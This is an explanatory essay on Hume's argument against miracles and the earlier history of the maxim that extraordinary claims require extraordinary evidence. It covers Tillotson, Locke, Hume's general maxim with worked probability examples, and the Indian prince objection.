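# Hume's argument against miracles and the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

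## Miracles, testimony and the demand for stronger proof before Hume

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is the rule of thumb that the stranger a claim is, the stronger the evidence a careful person should want before accepting it. Similar sayings predate both the American astronomer Carl Sagan, who is usually credited with the sentence, and the Scottish philosopher David Hume, whose 1748 essay "Of Miracles" is usually given as the source of the idea. *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021) lists dated examples. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi asked for extraordinary "proof" in 1975, two years before Sagan's version, and a clergyman made much the same demand in 1708, before Hume was born.

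Here "the maxim" means the general rule in any wording, and "the slogan" means the modern wording that Truzzi and Sagan made famous. People who have stated the maxim over three centuries did not all assert the same thing. Some were talking about events, others about theories. "Extraordinary" can mean rare, contrary to a law of nature, or merely contrary to what the hearer already believes, and the evidence required may be more of the usual sort or a different kind. A person can sensibly accept one such rule and reject another, so each version has to be examined for what its author claimed, and about what.

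### Miracles as credentials

The early versions belong mostly to a dispute about religion. Christian writers in England around 1700 held that God had revealed, through particular people, truths that reason could not have found unaided. Since anyone can claim to be sent by God, they usually argued that God marks out his real messengers with miracles. Tillotson, in *A discourse against transubstantiation* (1684), defined a miracle as a supernatural effect evident to the senses, whose purpose is to convince people of something they cannot see. The philosopher John Locke took the same view in *A Discourse of Miracles*, writing that the only miracles that matter to revelation are those that bear witness to the mission of the person who delivers it.

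Tillotson distinguished three groups of believers. Those who heard Jesus had the evidence of their own senses, those who heard the apostles had the word of eyewitnesses, and everyone since has had an account handed down in speech or writing. Later Christians therefore had only testimony, that is, other people's reports that the miracles happened. Falkenstein, in *Hume on Miracles*, sets out Locke's reasoning from testimony to faith: eyewitness reports give reasonable assurance that the miracle occurred, the miracle is a sign that the revelation comes from God, and a revelation from God warrants faith. If the reports are unreliable, the later steps fail too.

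Defenders of Christianity thought the reports of its miracles were very good. Tillotson argued that the apostles, unlike ordinary historians, had suffered persecution and death for what they said, and that even enemies of the new religion agreed about many of the facts. He concluded that nothing else as old had better historical evidence. The argument is still in use. *Locke and Hume on competing miracles* (Rockwood, 2022) describes Christian apologists who offer testimony of Jesus's miracles as evidence for Christianity. Attacking that testimony in print was dangerous in England, where a court convicted Thomas Woolston in 1729 over his discourses against the miracles of Christ.

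### Tillotson's argument against the real presence

Hume begins "Of Miracles" with an argument that he credits to John Tillotson, Archbishop of Canterbury from 1691 to 1694. The argument opposes the Roman Catholic doctrine of transubstantiation, or the real presence, which holds that the bread and wine at communion change in substance into the body and blood of Christ, though they still look and taste the same. Protestants denied it, and Tillotson attacked it several times, most fully in his 1684 *Discourse* (text available from Linguistic DNA), where he argues in four steps.

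Tillotson argues that a man who can be brought to deny what he sees has lost any ground for certainty. The senses sometimes err, but only the senses can correct the error. Suppose the Bible stated the doctrine of transubstantiation in the exact words of the Council of Trent, the sixteenth-century council that defined it for Catholics. A Catholic could prove to Tillotson that the words were there only by telling him to look at the page, and Tillotson could then appeal to the Catholic's own eyes, and to several of his other senses, to prove that the bread was still bread. Similarly, if someone worked a miracle to prove the doctrine, a spectator would have the evidence of his senses for the miracle and the same evidence against the doctrine. The two "would just balance one another", so a miracle could never prove it. Finally, Tillotson notes that the risen Jesus asked his disciples to look at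 his hands and feet and to handle him, so that they would know he was no ghost. If the Catholic account is true, Jesus had taught them a few days earlier to distrust exactly that sort of evidence.

A Catholic could reply that the senses perceive only appearances, and that transubstantiation leaves these unchanged, so it contradicts nothing anyone sees. The fourth step is Tillotson's best protection against this reply. If substance can differ from appearance in this way, the disciples might have touched bread that appeared to be flesh, and what Jesus offered them as proof would have proved nothing. The reply defends transubstantiation by weakening the evidence for the resurrection, which Catholics needed as much as Protestants did.

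Tillotson was not attacking miracles, which he calls the best external proof that Christianity has. He complains that the Catholic doctrine undermines them. His argument also differs slightly from the one that Hume attributes to him in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. In Hume's summary, the evidence for Christianity is weaker than the evidence of the senses, because the apostles themselves had only their senses to go by and the evidence "must diminish" as it passes to their disciples; and "a weaker evidence can never destroy a stronger". Tillotson does remark that people lack, for Christianity, the direct evidence of sense that they have against transubstantiation. But the argument he develops at length is that the evidence on the two sides is equally strong. He had already told his hearers in *A sermon preached at White-hall, April the 4th, 1679* that every man has as great evidence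 against the doctrine as anyone can claim to have that God revealed it. Hume may have had yet another text in mind: Pomona College's *Dr. Tillotson's Argument* (2023), a course handout, suggests the sermon on "The Hazard of Being Saved in the Church of Rome". The difference between Tillotson's argument and Hume's summary matters because equal evidence only leaves a doctrine unproved, while stronger evidence against it is a reason to reject it. Hume wanted that inequality for the argument "of a like nature" that he went on to build against reports of miracles.

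### Locke on testimony

The most influential English account before Hume's of why people should believe a report was Locke's, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Locke held that people should match their assent to the probability of the thing. For an event that someone could have observed, he based this probability on what people commonly observe in similar cases and on the particular testimony in this case.

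Belief comes easily when testimony agrees with experience. If every Englishman who mentions the matter says that it froze in England last winter, a person can doubt it almost as little as he doubts that seven and four make eleven. Locke calls this degree of belief assurance. The next degree down is confidence, which suits a report of something that usually happens. Most people prefer their private advantage to the public good, so when all the historians of Tiberius say that he did, it is extremely probable. Experience sometimes gives no reason to expect an event or to doubt it, as with the report that a man named Julius Caesar once beat a man named Pompey. Honest and uncontradicted witnesses are then enough to compel belief.

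When testimony runs against common experience, Locke writes, no precise rule for judging it is possible, because witnesses differ so much in ability, temperament and motive. A person has to weigh everything for and against the report, and believe, doubt or disbelieve it according to which side is heavier. In Locke's preceding chapter, a king of Siam who has never met with ice decides on such grounds that the Dutch ambassador is lying. Strangeness therefore counts against a report in Locke as it does later in Hume, though Locke gives no figure or formula for how much.

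Locke adds that testimony weakens as it gets further from the original witness. He approves of the English courts' rule that an attested copy of a record is admissible but a copy of that copy is not. A credible man who vouches for what he knows gives good proof, another who repeats his account gives weaker proof, and a third gives weaker still. Later repetition cannot make a story more probable than its first witness made it. Locke is criticizing people who think that opinions gain force with age. He does not apply the rule to the Gospels in that passage, but a reader easily could, and the remark about diminishing evidence that Hume attributes to Tillotson makes the same point.

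Locke makes one exception, for miracles, where "the strangeness of the fact lessens not the assent to a fair testimony". When a supernatural event suits the ends of a God who has power over the course of nature, he says, it may be better suited to win belief the further it departs from ordinary observation. Well-attested miracles are credible themselves and also lend credit to other truths.

The reasoning behind the exception seems to be that a sign has to stand out, since a cure that happened every week would not accredit anyone. This explains why strangeness helps to show that an event came from God. But Locke makes the bolder claim that strangeness does not make a report of the event less credible, which requires a hearer who already believes that God exists and has purposes a miracle would serve. Locke thought reason could establish God's existence, so he did not regard this as much to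 ask. He also limited the result, saying in the next paragraph that a person's assent to a revelation can be no stronger than the evidence that it is a revelation and that he has understood it correctly.

### The demand for extraordinary proof before 1748

Other believers did not rely on Locke's exception and accepted that religious claims needed unusual proof. Tillotson had come near to this view when he wrote that God, knowing how strong the prejudice of the heathen was, gave evidence for Christianity of "proportionable" strength to overcome it. But Tillotson meant evidence in proportion to the hearer's resistance, not to the improbability of the fact.

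In 1708 Benjamin Bayly, rector of a parish in Bristol, wrote of prophecy that "These matters being very extraordinary, will require a very extraordinary proof", as quoted by O'Toole. The full title of his book, *An essay on inspiration*, divides it into two questions: what proofs a prophet needs to be convinced himself, and what proofs he must produce to convince the world. Bayly's second question assumes that a true prophet could produce such proofs.

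Arthur Ashley Sykes, another Anglican clergyman, wrote in 1740 that "Every man has a right to demand extraordinary evidence for any extraordinary fact". In *The Principles and Connexion of Natural and Revealed Religion Distinctly Considered*, published the same year, he argued that revealed religion is as strictly rational as the religion people can work out without revelation. Two years later he published a book on the credibility of miracles. For him the demand was part of the case for Christianity, since a religion that rests on reason can let people ask for reasons.

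O'Toole's list gives two more sentences from these years, without their context. An anonymous text of 1738 calls something a matter of an extraordinary kind, for which "it is but reasonable in us to require extraordinary evidence". In 1741 John Straight wrote that assertions "so contrary to fact" need "some extraordinary proof to gain our credit and assent". Straight's phrase sounds like an objection to someone else's assertion, which would be a different use of the maxim from Bayly's or Sykes's, though a single sentence is weak evidence of what he was arguing. The four quotations show that Hume did not invent the demand and that it was not confined to unbelievers. Both preachers and their critics were still repeating it in the nineteenth century.

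A little arithmetic, which none of these writers used, makes the demand for stronger proof more exact. The prior odds of a claim are its chances of being true against its chances of being false before the evidence in question is counted. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the evidence. Suppose a box holds one genuine Roman coin for every 1,000 forgeries, and a test passes every genuine coin and one forgery in a hundred. The likelihood ratio is 100, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become odds of 1 to 10, and a coin that passes has about a 9% chance of being genuine. The test is good, but its likelihood ratio would have to exceed 1,000 to make a coin that passes more likely genuine than not.

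With testimony, the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the event happened than if the witness lied or was mistaken. Bayly's "very extraordinary proof" can then mean a ratio high enough to make up for very low prior odds. Locke's exception raises the prior odds, because if there is a God who wants to accredit a messenger, a strange event at the right moment is less improbable than strange events in general. It does not raise the likelihood ratio, because an impostor posing as God's messenger would also invent something striking and suited to God's purposes.

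The right that Sykes speaks of is closer to the burden of proof, a rule about which side must produce evidence and what to presume if it produces none. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries the burden, and if it brings no evidence, the court presumes innocence. The side that carries the burden need not be claiming anything improbable. Theft is common, for example, but a prosecutor must still prove each theft. A defender of the Gospels could accept Sykes's burden without conceding that the miracles were unlikely, and could add, as Tillotson had, that the apostles had already met it.

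## Hume's argument step by step

"Of Miracles", the tenth section of Hume's *Enquiry*, has two parts. In Part I, Hume works out how good testimony would have to be to make a miracle believable, and he assumes for the sake of argument that some testimony might be as good as testimony can get. In Part II, he drops this assumption and examines actual reports of miracles.

Part I depends on six premises:

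1. A wise person proportions belief to the evidence.
2. People have reason to trust testimony only because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts.
3. Testimony therefore loses force as the fact it reports becomes more unusual.
4. A miracle violates a law of nature.
5. A law of nature rests on uniform experience, and uniform experience amounts to a proof.
6. So even the best testimony for a miracle only sets one proof against another.

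### Weighing experience

Hume holds that experience is the only guide to matters of fact, and a fallible one. Someone in Britain who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons well, even if he turns out to be wrong in a particular case. Hume calls an argument from entirely uniform experience a proof, and an argument from mixed experience a probability. People have proofs in this sense that everyone dies, that lead does not hang in the air by itself and that fire consumes wood, though these proofs are not logical demonstrations. In Section VI of the same book, "Of Probability", Hume contrasts fire, which has always burned, with rhubarb and opium, which have not worked on every patient who took them.

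For mixed cases, Hume's rule is to subtract the smaller number of instances from the greater, and the remainder is the force of the stronger side. He says that a hundred instances on one side and fifty on the other "afford a doubtful expectation", while a hundred against one give a fairly strong assurance. The rule agrees with these judgments, since it leaves 50 in the first case and 99 in the second.

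Subtracting the smaller number from the larger does not always give a sensible result. Suppose a medicine has cured 1,000 patients and failed 900. The remainder is 100, slightly more than the 99 left by a hundred successes and one failure, yet the medicine does scarcely better than a coin toss. Expectation should depend on the proportion between the two numbers, and Hume himself relies on proportion in Section VI. There he imagines a die with one figure on four sides and another on the remaining two, then a die with a thousand sides alike and one different, and he says that people weight each outcome by how often it has occurred. It seems fair to read the subtraction as a loose description of weighing evidence rather than an exact rule.

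Other difficulties remain even if proportions replace remainders. Someone has to decide which instances to count. Hume notes that frost in January is more certain in northern countries than in southern ones, so a count for the whole of Europe would mislead people in both places. If nobody has ever observed an event, its count is zero, and subtracting zero leaves the opposing experience at full strength without measuring how improbable the event is. Some critics think Hume in this way rules out miracles before hearing any witness. And when testimony conflicts with a law of nature, the two sides count different things. There is no obvious way to subtract the number of honest reports people have heard from the number of dead bodies that have stayed dead. The general maxim makes the two sides comparable by expressing both as probabilities.

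### Testimony and the strangeness of the fact

Hume argues that people learn from experience to trust testimony. Reasoning alone cannot reveal a connection between a man's saying that something happened and its having happened. People have found that memory is fairly reliable, that most people are inclined to tell the truth, and that liars are ashamed when caught. Without this experience, Hume writes, they would never place the least confidence in what others tell them. Nobody relies on a man who is delirious or notorious for lying.

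The rest of the argument depends on the premise that the authority of witnesses comes from experience. If the laws of nature also come from experience, then testimony that conflicts with them belongs to the same body of evidence, and a person can ask which part is stronger. Someone who thought that people are entitled to take each other's word without first checking a track record could resist Hume here. But even that person would presumably stop trusting a witness whose story was strange enough, so the disagreement may matter less in the cases that interest Hume than in general.

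Hume lists ordinary grounds for doubting a report. The witnesses may contradict each other, be few or of doubtful character, stand to gain from what they say, hesitate, or insist too violently. He then adds a ground unrelated to the witnesses, which is that testimony for an unusual fact loses force "in proportion as the fact is more or less unusual". His example is a Roman proverb from the statesman Cato's lifetime: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato." People who said this were not accusing Cato of dishonesty. Internet Infidels' *Hume's Beautiful Argument* (2019) gives a modern equivalent, in which Mother Teresa announces that she flew to her Nobel ceremony by flapping her arms.

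Locke had already said that common experience can count against a report, but he thought no precise rule was possible. Hume explains that it does so because the experience that gives us some assurance in the witness also gives us some assurance that the event did not happen, and each weakens the other. The same essay from Internet Infidels judges a report by what amounts to its likelihood ratio, using the example of a man who says he saw Bigfoot in the woods. He would probably say so if he had, but people who have not seen Bigfoot also say they have, so his report is weak evidence.

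### Marvels and miracles

The argument so far applies to any unusual event. Hume then distinguishes a marvel, which is merely very unusual, from a miracle, which he defines as "a violation of the laws of nature". The sudden death of a seemingly healthy man is unusual, but people have often seen it happen. A dead man coming back to life is a miracle, because "that has never been observed in any age or country". Hume reasons that an event must go against uniform experience to count as a miracle, and that since uniform experience is a proof, there is a proof against every miracle.

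In a footnote, Hume defines a miracle more strictly, as a breach of a law of nature that God or some other invisible agent has deliberately brought about. He gives this definition because some events are miraculous only in their circumstances. Clouds often pour rain, but if a man who claimed divine authority ordered them to and it rained at once, and if nobody could put this down to coincidence, it would be a miracle. Hume adds that raising a feather, when the wind is very slightly too weak to lift it, is as real a miracle as raising a house, though people would not notice it.

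According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Aquinas used an older definition of a miracle, as an event that exceeds the productive power of nature. A believer who uses it can accept everything experience teaches about what nature does and add that, on this occasion, something other than nature was at work. Hume's first definition makes the conflict with experience part of what the word means. Aquinas's definition does not remove the evidence against a miracle report, since the believer still has to explain why anyone should accept a report of something that nobody has otherwise seen. But it is less obvious on his definition that this evidence has to be as strong as evidence can be.

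Hume also uses the word "miracle" in a puzzling way, calling one event "more miraculous" than another and speaking of rejecting "the greater miracle". *The Everlasting Check*, a study of the argument, notes that this is hard to understand if a miracle is just a violation of a law, since an event either violates a law or does not. The comparison makes sense if "more miraculous" means that experience provides stronger evidence against the event. On that reading, marvels and miracles lie on the same scale, with miracles at the far end. It is also easier to see how proofs can differ in strength, as Hume says they do, since one uniform experience can be longer and more varied than another.

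Hume allows that testimony can also amount to a proof, if reports of that kind have always matched the facts. He then supposes that a miracle is supported by such testimony. This sets one proof against another, and the stronger must prevail, though the weaker one reduces its force.

### The general maxim

Hume concludes from this, as a "general maxim", that testimony can establish a miracle only if it is "of such a kind, that its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. He adds that even then the two arguments partly destroy each other, and the hearer is entitled only to the assurance that remains.

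Hume imagines someone telling him that they saw a dead man restored to life. He asks whether it is more probable that this person should "either deceive or be deceived" or that the event really happened. The witness may be lying, or may be honest but mistaken, for instance because the man was never dead. Hume weighs one miracle against the other and rejects the greater. The witness can claim Hume's belief only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the dead man to have revived.

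Invented figures (not Hume's) make the comparison easier to see. Suppose that before hearing the story, a listener would have put the chance of such a revival at one in a trillion, and the chance that this man would tell him this story when no revival had happened at one in ten million. That makes the man a very good witness, but the story is still 100,000 times more likely to be false than true, so the listener should not believe him.

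Now suppose that a second, equally reliable man tells the same story, and that he has not talked to the first and has no reason of his own to invent it. The chance that both would tell it falsely is one in 100 trillion (one in ten million multiplied by itself), which is smaller than the chance of the revival. The falsehood of the testimony is now more "miraculous" than the event, and the odds are 100 to 1 that the event happened. The example also illustrates the second half of the maxim, because the improbability of the revival still weakens the testimony, leaving the listener with about a 1% chance that both witnesses are wrong rather than one in 100 trillion.

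The calculation assumes that a man who saw a revival would certainly report it. If such witnesses often kept quiet, the listener would have to compare the chance of a false report with the chance of a true report, rather than with the chance of the revival itself. The calculation also assumes that the listener can put a number on the chance of a false story of this kind. This is different from the witness's general record for accuracy, as Richard Price later argued with the example of a newspaper reporting a lottery result. Finally, it assumes that the listener gives the revival some chance, however small. Whether Hume would allow this is part of the dispute over how strong the essay's conclusion is.

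On its face, the maxim allows testimony to establish a miracle. Some critics have used elaborate probability theory to prove that enough independent witnesses can overcome any small initial probability, but an Internet Infidels essay replies that this is no criticism, since Hume concedes the point at the end of Part I. The essay also calls the maxim trivial, because people compare the reliability of a report with the improbability of the event whenever they judge testimony. That seems right. If so, the argument is interesting because of how improbable Hume thinks a miracle is and how often he thinks people report miracles falsely. He discusses false reports in Part II.

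### The record of actual reports

Hume begins Part II by admitting that he was "a great deal too liberal" in Part I when he supposed that testimony for a miracle might amount to a proof. He gives four reasons for thinking it never has. All four are about the actual witnesses in history, so the facts they rest on could in principle have been different. Someone could therefore accept the general maxim in full and still think Hume misjudged the history.

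His first reason is that no miracle in history has had enough witnesses of the right sort. They would need the good sense and learning to rule out delusion, the integrity to rule out fraud, and a reputation they would lose if they were caught. The event would also have to happen so publicly, and in so celebrated a part of the world, that nobody could have hidden a deception. These requirements are reasonable, and they address the ways a report can be false. But Internet Infidels, which otherwise defends Hume, points out that he has only asserted that no miracle meets them. A Christian who thinks, as Tillotson did, that the apostles had the necessary integrity has so far no reason to change his mind.

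The next reason is that people enjoy surprise and wonder. Hume observes that they ordinarily reject somewhat unusual stories but more readily accept an utterly absurd one, because of the very absurdity that should discredit it. He compares this to country gossip about marriages. When two young people of similar rank have met twice, the neighbours say they are engaged, because everyone likes to be first with interesting news. Hume thinks religion makes such stories even less reliable. A believer may imagine seeing what is not there, or may knowingly tell a false story for the sake of a holy cause, and being a prophet is flattering.

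Of the four reasons, this one connects best with Part I. If people like strange stories, then false reports of strange events are more common than false reports of dull ones, so the likelihood ratio is lower for the very events whose prior odds are already lowest. We now have better evidence for this than Hume did. Internet Infidels describes gatherings at Conyers, Georgia, where a woman claimed to receive visits from the Virgin Mary and people reported that the sun was spinning. A sceptic set up a telescope with a solar filter so that anyone could check. The sun was behaving normally, but people around him kept saying that it was not, apparently in good faith. Many honest witnesses are therefore weaker evidence when they all came expecting to see the same thing.

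Hume also argues that reports of miracles "abound among ignorant and barbarous nations", or come down to civilised peoples from such ancestors. He says that the early histories of every nation attribute battles and famines to supernatural causes, which become rarer as the historian approaches more enlightened times. He cites the Greek satirist Lucian's account of Alexander, a false prophet who began in Paphlagonia, a backward region of Asia Minor, and ended with followers among the most eminent men in Rome. Hume thinks that if Alexander had started in Athens, the philosophers there would have exposed him at once.

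The claim shows plain contempt for whole peoples, and it fits badly with Hume's own examples. Of the miracles he presents as well attested, the three he discusses at most length come from Alexandria under the Roman Empire, a Spanish cathedral city and the Paris of his own day, which he calls "the most eminent theatre that is now in the world". A more modest point about checking survives. If a story begins where nobody is able or willing to investigate it, it can reach critics only after it has spread, and Hume remarks that the learned usually ignore a new religion until the records and witnesses that could have settled the question are gone. This is a reason to doubt such stories, whatever the people who first told them were like.

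Finally, Hume argues that the miracles of different religions count against each other. A miracle reported in support of one religion is also evidence against all other religions, and so against those religions' miracles. He compares this conflict of testimony to the one a judge faces when two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others swear that he was two hundred leagues away at the time.

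The comparison depends on the religions being incompatible, which Hume takes for granted when he writes that in religion "whatever is different is contrary". *Hume, Contrary Miracles, and Religion as We Find It* cites several philosophers, including Richard Swinburne and J.C.A. Gaskin, who reply that this is often untrue. Worshipping one god need not exclude worshipping another, especially when both belong to the same pantheon. If a priest of Athena worked a miracle, reports about Apollo would become more credible. The argument works only between religions that reject each other's miracles. Even then, it shows at most that some of the stories must be false, and a believer will say he already thought the other religion's stories were false. To show more than that, Hume must add that the evidence on each side is about equally good, so that an outsider has no reason to favour one.

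### The best-attested cases

Hume then describes three miracles for which the testimony looks strong. The Roman historian Tacitus reports that the emperor Vespasian, on the instructions of the god Serapis, cured a blind man with his spittle and a lame man with a touch of his foot. Tacitus was not given to superstition, and eyewitnesses confirmed the story after Vespasian's family had lost power and could no longer reward them for lying. The French cardinal de Retz, passing through Saragossa, met a man who had served for years as a one-legged doorkeeper at the cathedral. The man was said to have recovered his missing leg by rubbing holy oil on the stump. The cardinal saw both legs, and the clergy vouched for the cure.

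De Retz himself seems not to have believed the story of the regrown leg, and Hume commends him for seeing that one can reject a false story without tracing exactly how it arose. This follows from the general maxim, because a person can judge, without knowing who was responsible, that a mistake or fraud is more probable than a leg growing back.

The hardest case is the tomb of the Abbé Pâris in Paris, where people reported many cures. Pâris was a Jansenist, a member of a movement within French Catholicism. Hume concedes that judges of unquestioned integrity examined many of the miracles on the spot, and that the witnesses were credible and distinguished. He also concedes that the Jesuits never managed to clearly refute the miracles, though they were learned, had the support of the authorities and were determined enemies of the Jansenists. Hume sets only "the absolute impossibility or miraculous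 nature of the events" against all these witnesses. He says reasonable people will regard that alone as sufficient refutation.

This passage is difficult to square with the rest. Hume grants the cures nearly everything he said no miracle had ever had, and he leaves out the comparison his own maxim requires. He should have asked how probable it was that so many people would be wrong about cures at the tomb of a man they thought a saint, and he could have answered by pointing to the love of wonder and the loyalty of a religious party. He may have expected the reader to make this comparison. Read literally, however, the passage implies that the nature of the event settles the matter whatever the witnesses are like. It is among the best evidence for readers who think Hume's conclusion was stronger than his maxim.

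Hume's summary of the discussion combines a historical claim with a general rule. He writes that testimony for a miracle has never "amounted to a probability, much less to a proof". He then states that no human testimony can prove a miracle so as to make it "a just foundation for any such system of religion". In the next paragraph he asks readers to notice the restriction to religion, and says that outside religion there might be violations of the usual course of nature that testimony could prove.

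### Eight days of darkness and the return of Queen Elizabeth

He illustrates the limit with two imaginary cases. In the first, all authors in all languages agree that the whole earth was in total darkness for eight days from 1 January 1600. The tradition is still lively among the people, and travellers bring back the same account from every foreign country. Hume says that philosophers, a term that for him includes scientists, ought to accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes.

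In Hume's second example, all the historians of England agree that Queen Elizabeth died on 1 January 1600. Her physicians and the whole court saw her before and after her death, Parliament proclaimed her successor, and after a month in the grave she reappeared, took back the throne and governed for three more years. (The real Elizabeth reigned until 1603.) Hume says that he would be surprised at so many odd circumstances but would not have the least inclination to believe that she had come back to life. He would accept that there had been an apparent death, a burial and a new monarch, but deny that the death was real. Even if he were told how hard such a deception would be and how little the queen had to gain by it, he would reply that "the knavery and folly of men are such common phenomena" that he would sooner believe almost any combination of them than a resurrection.

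The two cases differ partly in their witnesses. A false report of the darkness would require people in every country, who had no contact and no common interest, to make up the same story with the same date. *David Hume and Miracles*, a textbook chapter, gives this as the reason for accepting the report, since it is more likely that something strange happened in nature than that all of these people are wrong. A false report of Elizabeth's death would require only the cooperation of the queen, some physicians and the court. The historians could all be honest and careful and still be wrong, because they all depend on what a few people chose to show, so their number adds little to the evidence that she died.

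The events also differ. Hume writes that many analogies make the decay and dissolution of nature probable, so a phenomenon tending that way "comes within the reach of human testimony" if the testimony is very extensive and uniform. People have seen eclipses, storms and dark skies, and they can imagine something larger of the same sort happening. Nobody has seen anything like a return to life after a month in the grave. Internet Infidels treats eight days of darkness as just as prodigious and inexplicable as a resurrection, but this seems to miss Hume's point about analogy, which makes the darkness more probable than the resurrection before anyone testifies to it.

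This creates a difficulty for Hume, though. He introduces the darkness as an example of "miracles, or violations of the usual course of nature", and then says that philosophers should look for its natural causes. If they found some, the darkness would not have violated a law, and by his own definitions it would have been a marvel rather than a miracle. The example therefore shows that testimony can establish a very strange event, but less clearly that it can establish a miracle. Of his two examples, the queen's return from the dead is closer to a miracle, and he rejects it.

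### Why a God does not improve the odds

Hume is harsher still if someone offers the queen's return as the foundation of a new religion. People have so often fallen for stories of that kind, he says, that this circumstance is "a full proof of a cheat", and sensible people will reject the story without further examination. He recommends a general rule of never giving any attention to testimony for religious miracles. This rule is easy to defend as a way of saving time, since someone who has looked into many such stories and found them all false may reasonably skip the next one. But it is stronger than his general maxim, because someone who ignores testimony cannot find out whether it meets the maxim's standard.

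In the same passage, Hume answers Locke's exception for miracles, though he does not name Locke there. Locke had argued that an event's strangeness could make it more credible if the event suited God's purposes. Hume replies that ascribing an event to an Almighty being does not make it "a whit more probable". People know what such a being does only from experience of his productions in the usual course of nature, in which the dead do not return to life. The question is therefore still whether false testimony about religious miracles is more common than failures of the laws of nature.

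In the next section of the *Enquiry*, Hume gives a general reason through a friend who speaks on behalf of Epicurus. When we infer a cause from its effect, we may attribute to the cause only what is needed to produce that effect. If a ten-ounce weight rises in one pan of a scale, the weight in the other pan must be more than ten ounces, but we cannot conclude that it is more than a hundred. Likewise, the order of the world may show that there is a designer, but not that the designer sends messengers and confirms their authority with signs.

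This is a good reply to someone who believes in God only because of the order of nature, but it has less force against someone who has other reasons. Internet Infidels gives the example of a devout Jew who reads the Gospels for the first time. He already believes that God has intervened in history, for example by parting the Red Sea, so he may reasonably start with less doubt about the resurrection than Hume would. Hume would answer that the belief about the Red Sea also rests on testimony and has to pass the same test. Near the end of the essay, he asks the reader to treat the Pentateuch, the first five books of the Bible, as the work of a merely human historian, and to consider whether its falsehood would be more miraculous than all the miracles in it. The test also applies to prophecy, for which Bayly had demanded very extraordinary proof, because Hume counts every true prophecy as a miracle.

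### What Hume requires of the evidence

Hume always asks of a report whether it is more improbable that the report is false or that the event happened. He does not require a special kind of evidence for miracles, such as a physical trace or a repeatable trial, and in Part I he does not say that testimony is the wrong sort of evidence. The nearest he comes to the modern slogan is a footnote about an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost. There he says that people in a warm climate may call the freezing of water "extraordinary", and that it "requires a pretty strong testimony" before they can believe it. Strong testimony differs from other testimony only in having more or better witnesses and less chance that they are all wrong together. In the case of the eight days of darkness, Hume thinks that books, popular tradition and travellers' reports would be enough to make the event certain.

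## What lies outside experience and what contradicts it: Hume's Indian prince

The Indian prince in Hume's footnote is a problem for his argument because the prince follows Hume's rules and reaches a false conclusion. Locke told an earlier version of the story, in which the Dutch ambassador tells the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes gets so hard in cold weather that men walk on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king answers that he has believed the ambassador's strange stories so far because he took him for a sober, fair man, "but now I am sure you lie". Locke uses the story to show that when a man's experience has always been "quite contrary" to a report, and he has never heard of anything like it, he will hardly believe even a witness of spotless reputation.

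Defenders of miracles used stories of this kind against people who dismissed whatever seemed contrary to nature. In the sixteenth century Thomas More imagined an Indian who had never left his country or seen a white person, and so thought it against human nature to be white. More asked who would be in the wrong if this man concluded that everyone who told him otherwise was lying. A critic of Hume could ask the same about the king of Siam, because if experience justifies rejecting testimony for a resurrection, it seems to justify rejecting testimony for ice too.

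Hume did not answer this objection in the first edition of the *Enquiry* (1748). He added a paragraph to the 1750 edition, in which the king becomes an Indian prince. He then wrote a further note, which reached the printer too late to go in its proper place. The printer put it on the last page, explaining that the author lived far from the press. It became a footnote in later editions.

### Hume's distinction

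In the added paragraph, Hume writes that the prince "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first reports of frost. Only very strong testimony could persuade him of facts that arose from natural conditions he did not know and that were so little like what he had always experienced. But Hume does not accept Locke's description of such a man's experience as contrary to the report. He says the effects of frost were "not contrary" to the prince's experience, though they were "not conformable to it".

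Hume explains the difference in the footnote. Someone who has always lived in a hot country has no experience of what water does in a cold one. Taking water somewhere cold is a new experiment for him, and he can only guess the result by analogy. Hume thinks that analogy would mislead him, because water changes from liquid to hard all at once at the freezing point rather than thickening gradually as it cools. A rational Indian would therefore not expect ice, and a report of it is extraordinary to him. It is not a report of a miracle, because for Hume uniform experience counts against an event only "where all the circumstances are the same". If the rivers of Sumatra froze, the inhabitants ought to call it a prodigy, since they have always seen those rivers flow. But they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they cannot be sure what it does there.

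The distinction clearly has some merit. Suppose the ambassador had said that the river outside the king's palace froze yesterday at noon, in the usual heat, while the king was away. That would conflict directly with what the king had seen the river do on thousands of similar days. The story about Holland concerns a place colder than any he has visited, so those days are weaker evidence against it.

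### Which circumstances count

Hume does not explain how to tell a new circumstance from an exception to a known regularity. No two events have the same circumstances, since they differ at least in time or place. If every difference mattered, uniform experience would never count against anything. A Christian could say that nobody has observed what happens to a dead man whom God intends to raise, and the resurrection would then lie outside our experience just as ice lay outside the prince's. According to *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998), Hume's early critics similarly argued that miracles are no more contrary to our uniform experience than ice was to the prince's. If only some differences matter, a person has to know which ones, and the prince did not know what cold does to water.

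Hume could reply that the prince had some evidence that temperature affects whether a substance is liquid or solid, since ghee sets on a cool night and melts again in the heat, and molten metal hardens as it cools. People can also recognise cold without referring to ice, so anyone who doubts the story can take water to a cold place and see whether it freezes. With a miracle, often the only sign that God intended to raise a particular man is the report that the man rose, so God's supposed intention gives no separate reason to expect the event. A believer might point to an earlier prophecy, but Hume would count its fulfilment as another miracle.

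It also matters whose experience Hume means. He calls a resurrection a miracle because nobody has observed one "in any age or country". By that standard ice was never a miracle, since the Dutch and the Russians saw it in winter. But the prince cannot use the standard, because all he has to go on is the testimony about Holland that he is trying to judge. George Campbell, a Scottish minister who answered Hume in 1762, distinguished personal experience from experience derived from testimony. Most of what anyone knows about the laws of nature comes from testimony. A European who says that the dead have never risen in any country is relying on many reports, so he is not simply setting experience against testimony.

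No law of nature rests on experience of every circumstance. Hume gives as one example of a law that lead cannot, of itself, remain suspended in the air. Lead does remain suspended in the air of an orbiting spacecraft's cabin, because the lead and the spacecraft are falling together. Hume would have had at least as much reason to disbelieve a traveller who described this as the prince had to disbelieve in ice. The law was accurate everywhere anyone had been. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, notes that Hume does not ask whether our own understanding of the laws of nature might be inadequate, as the prince's was.

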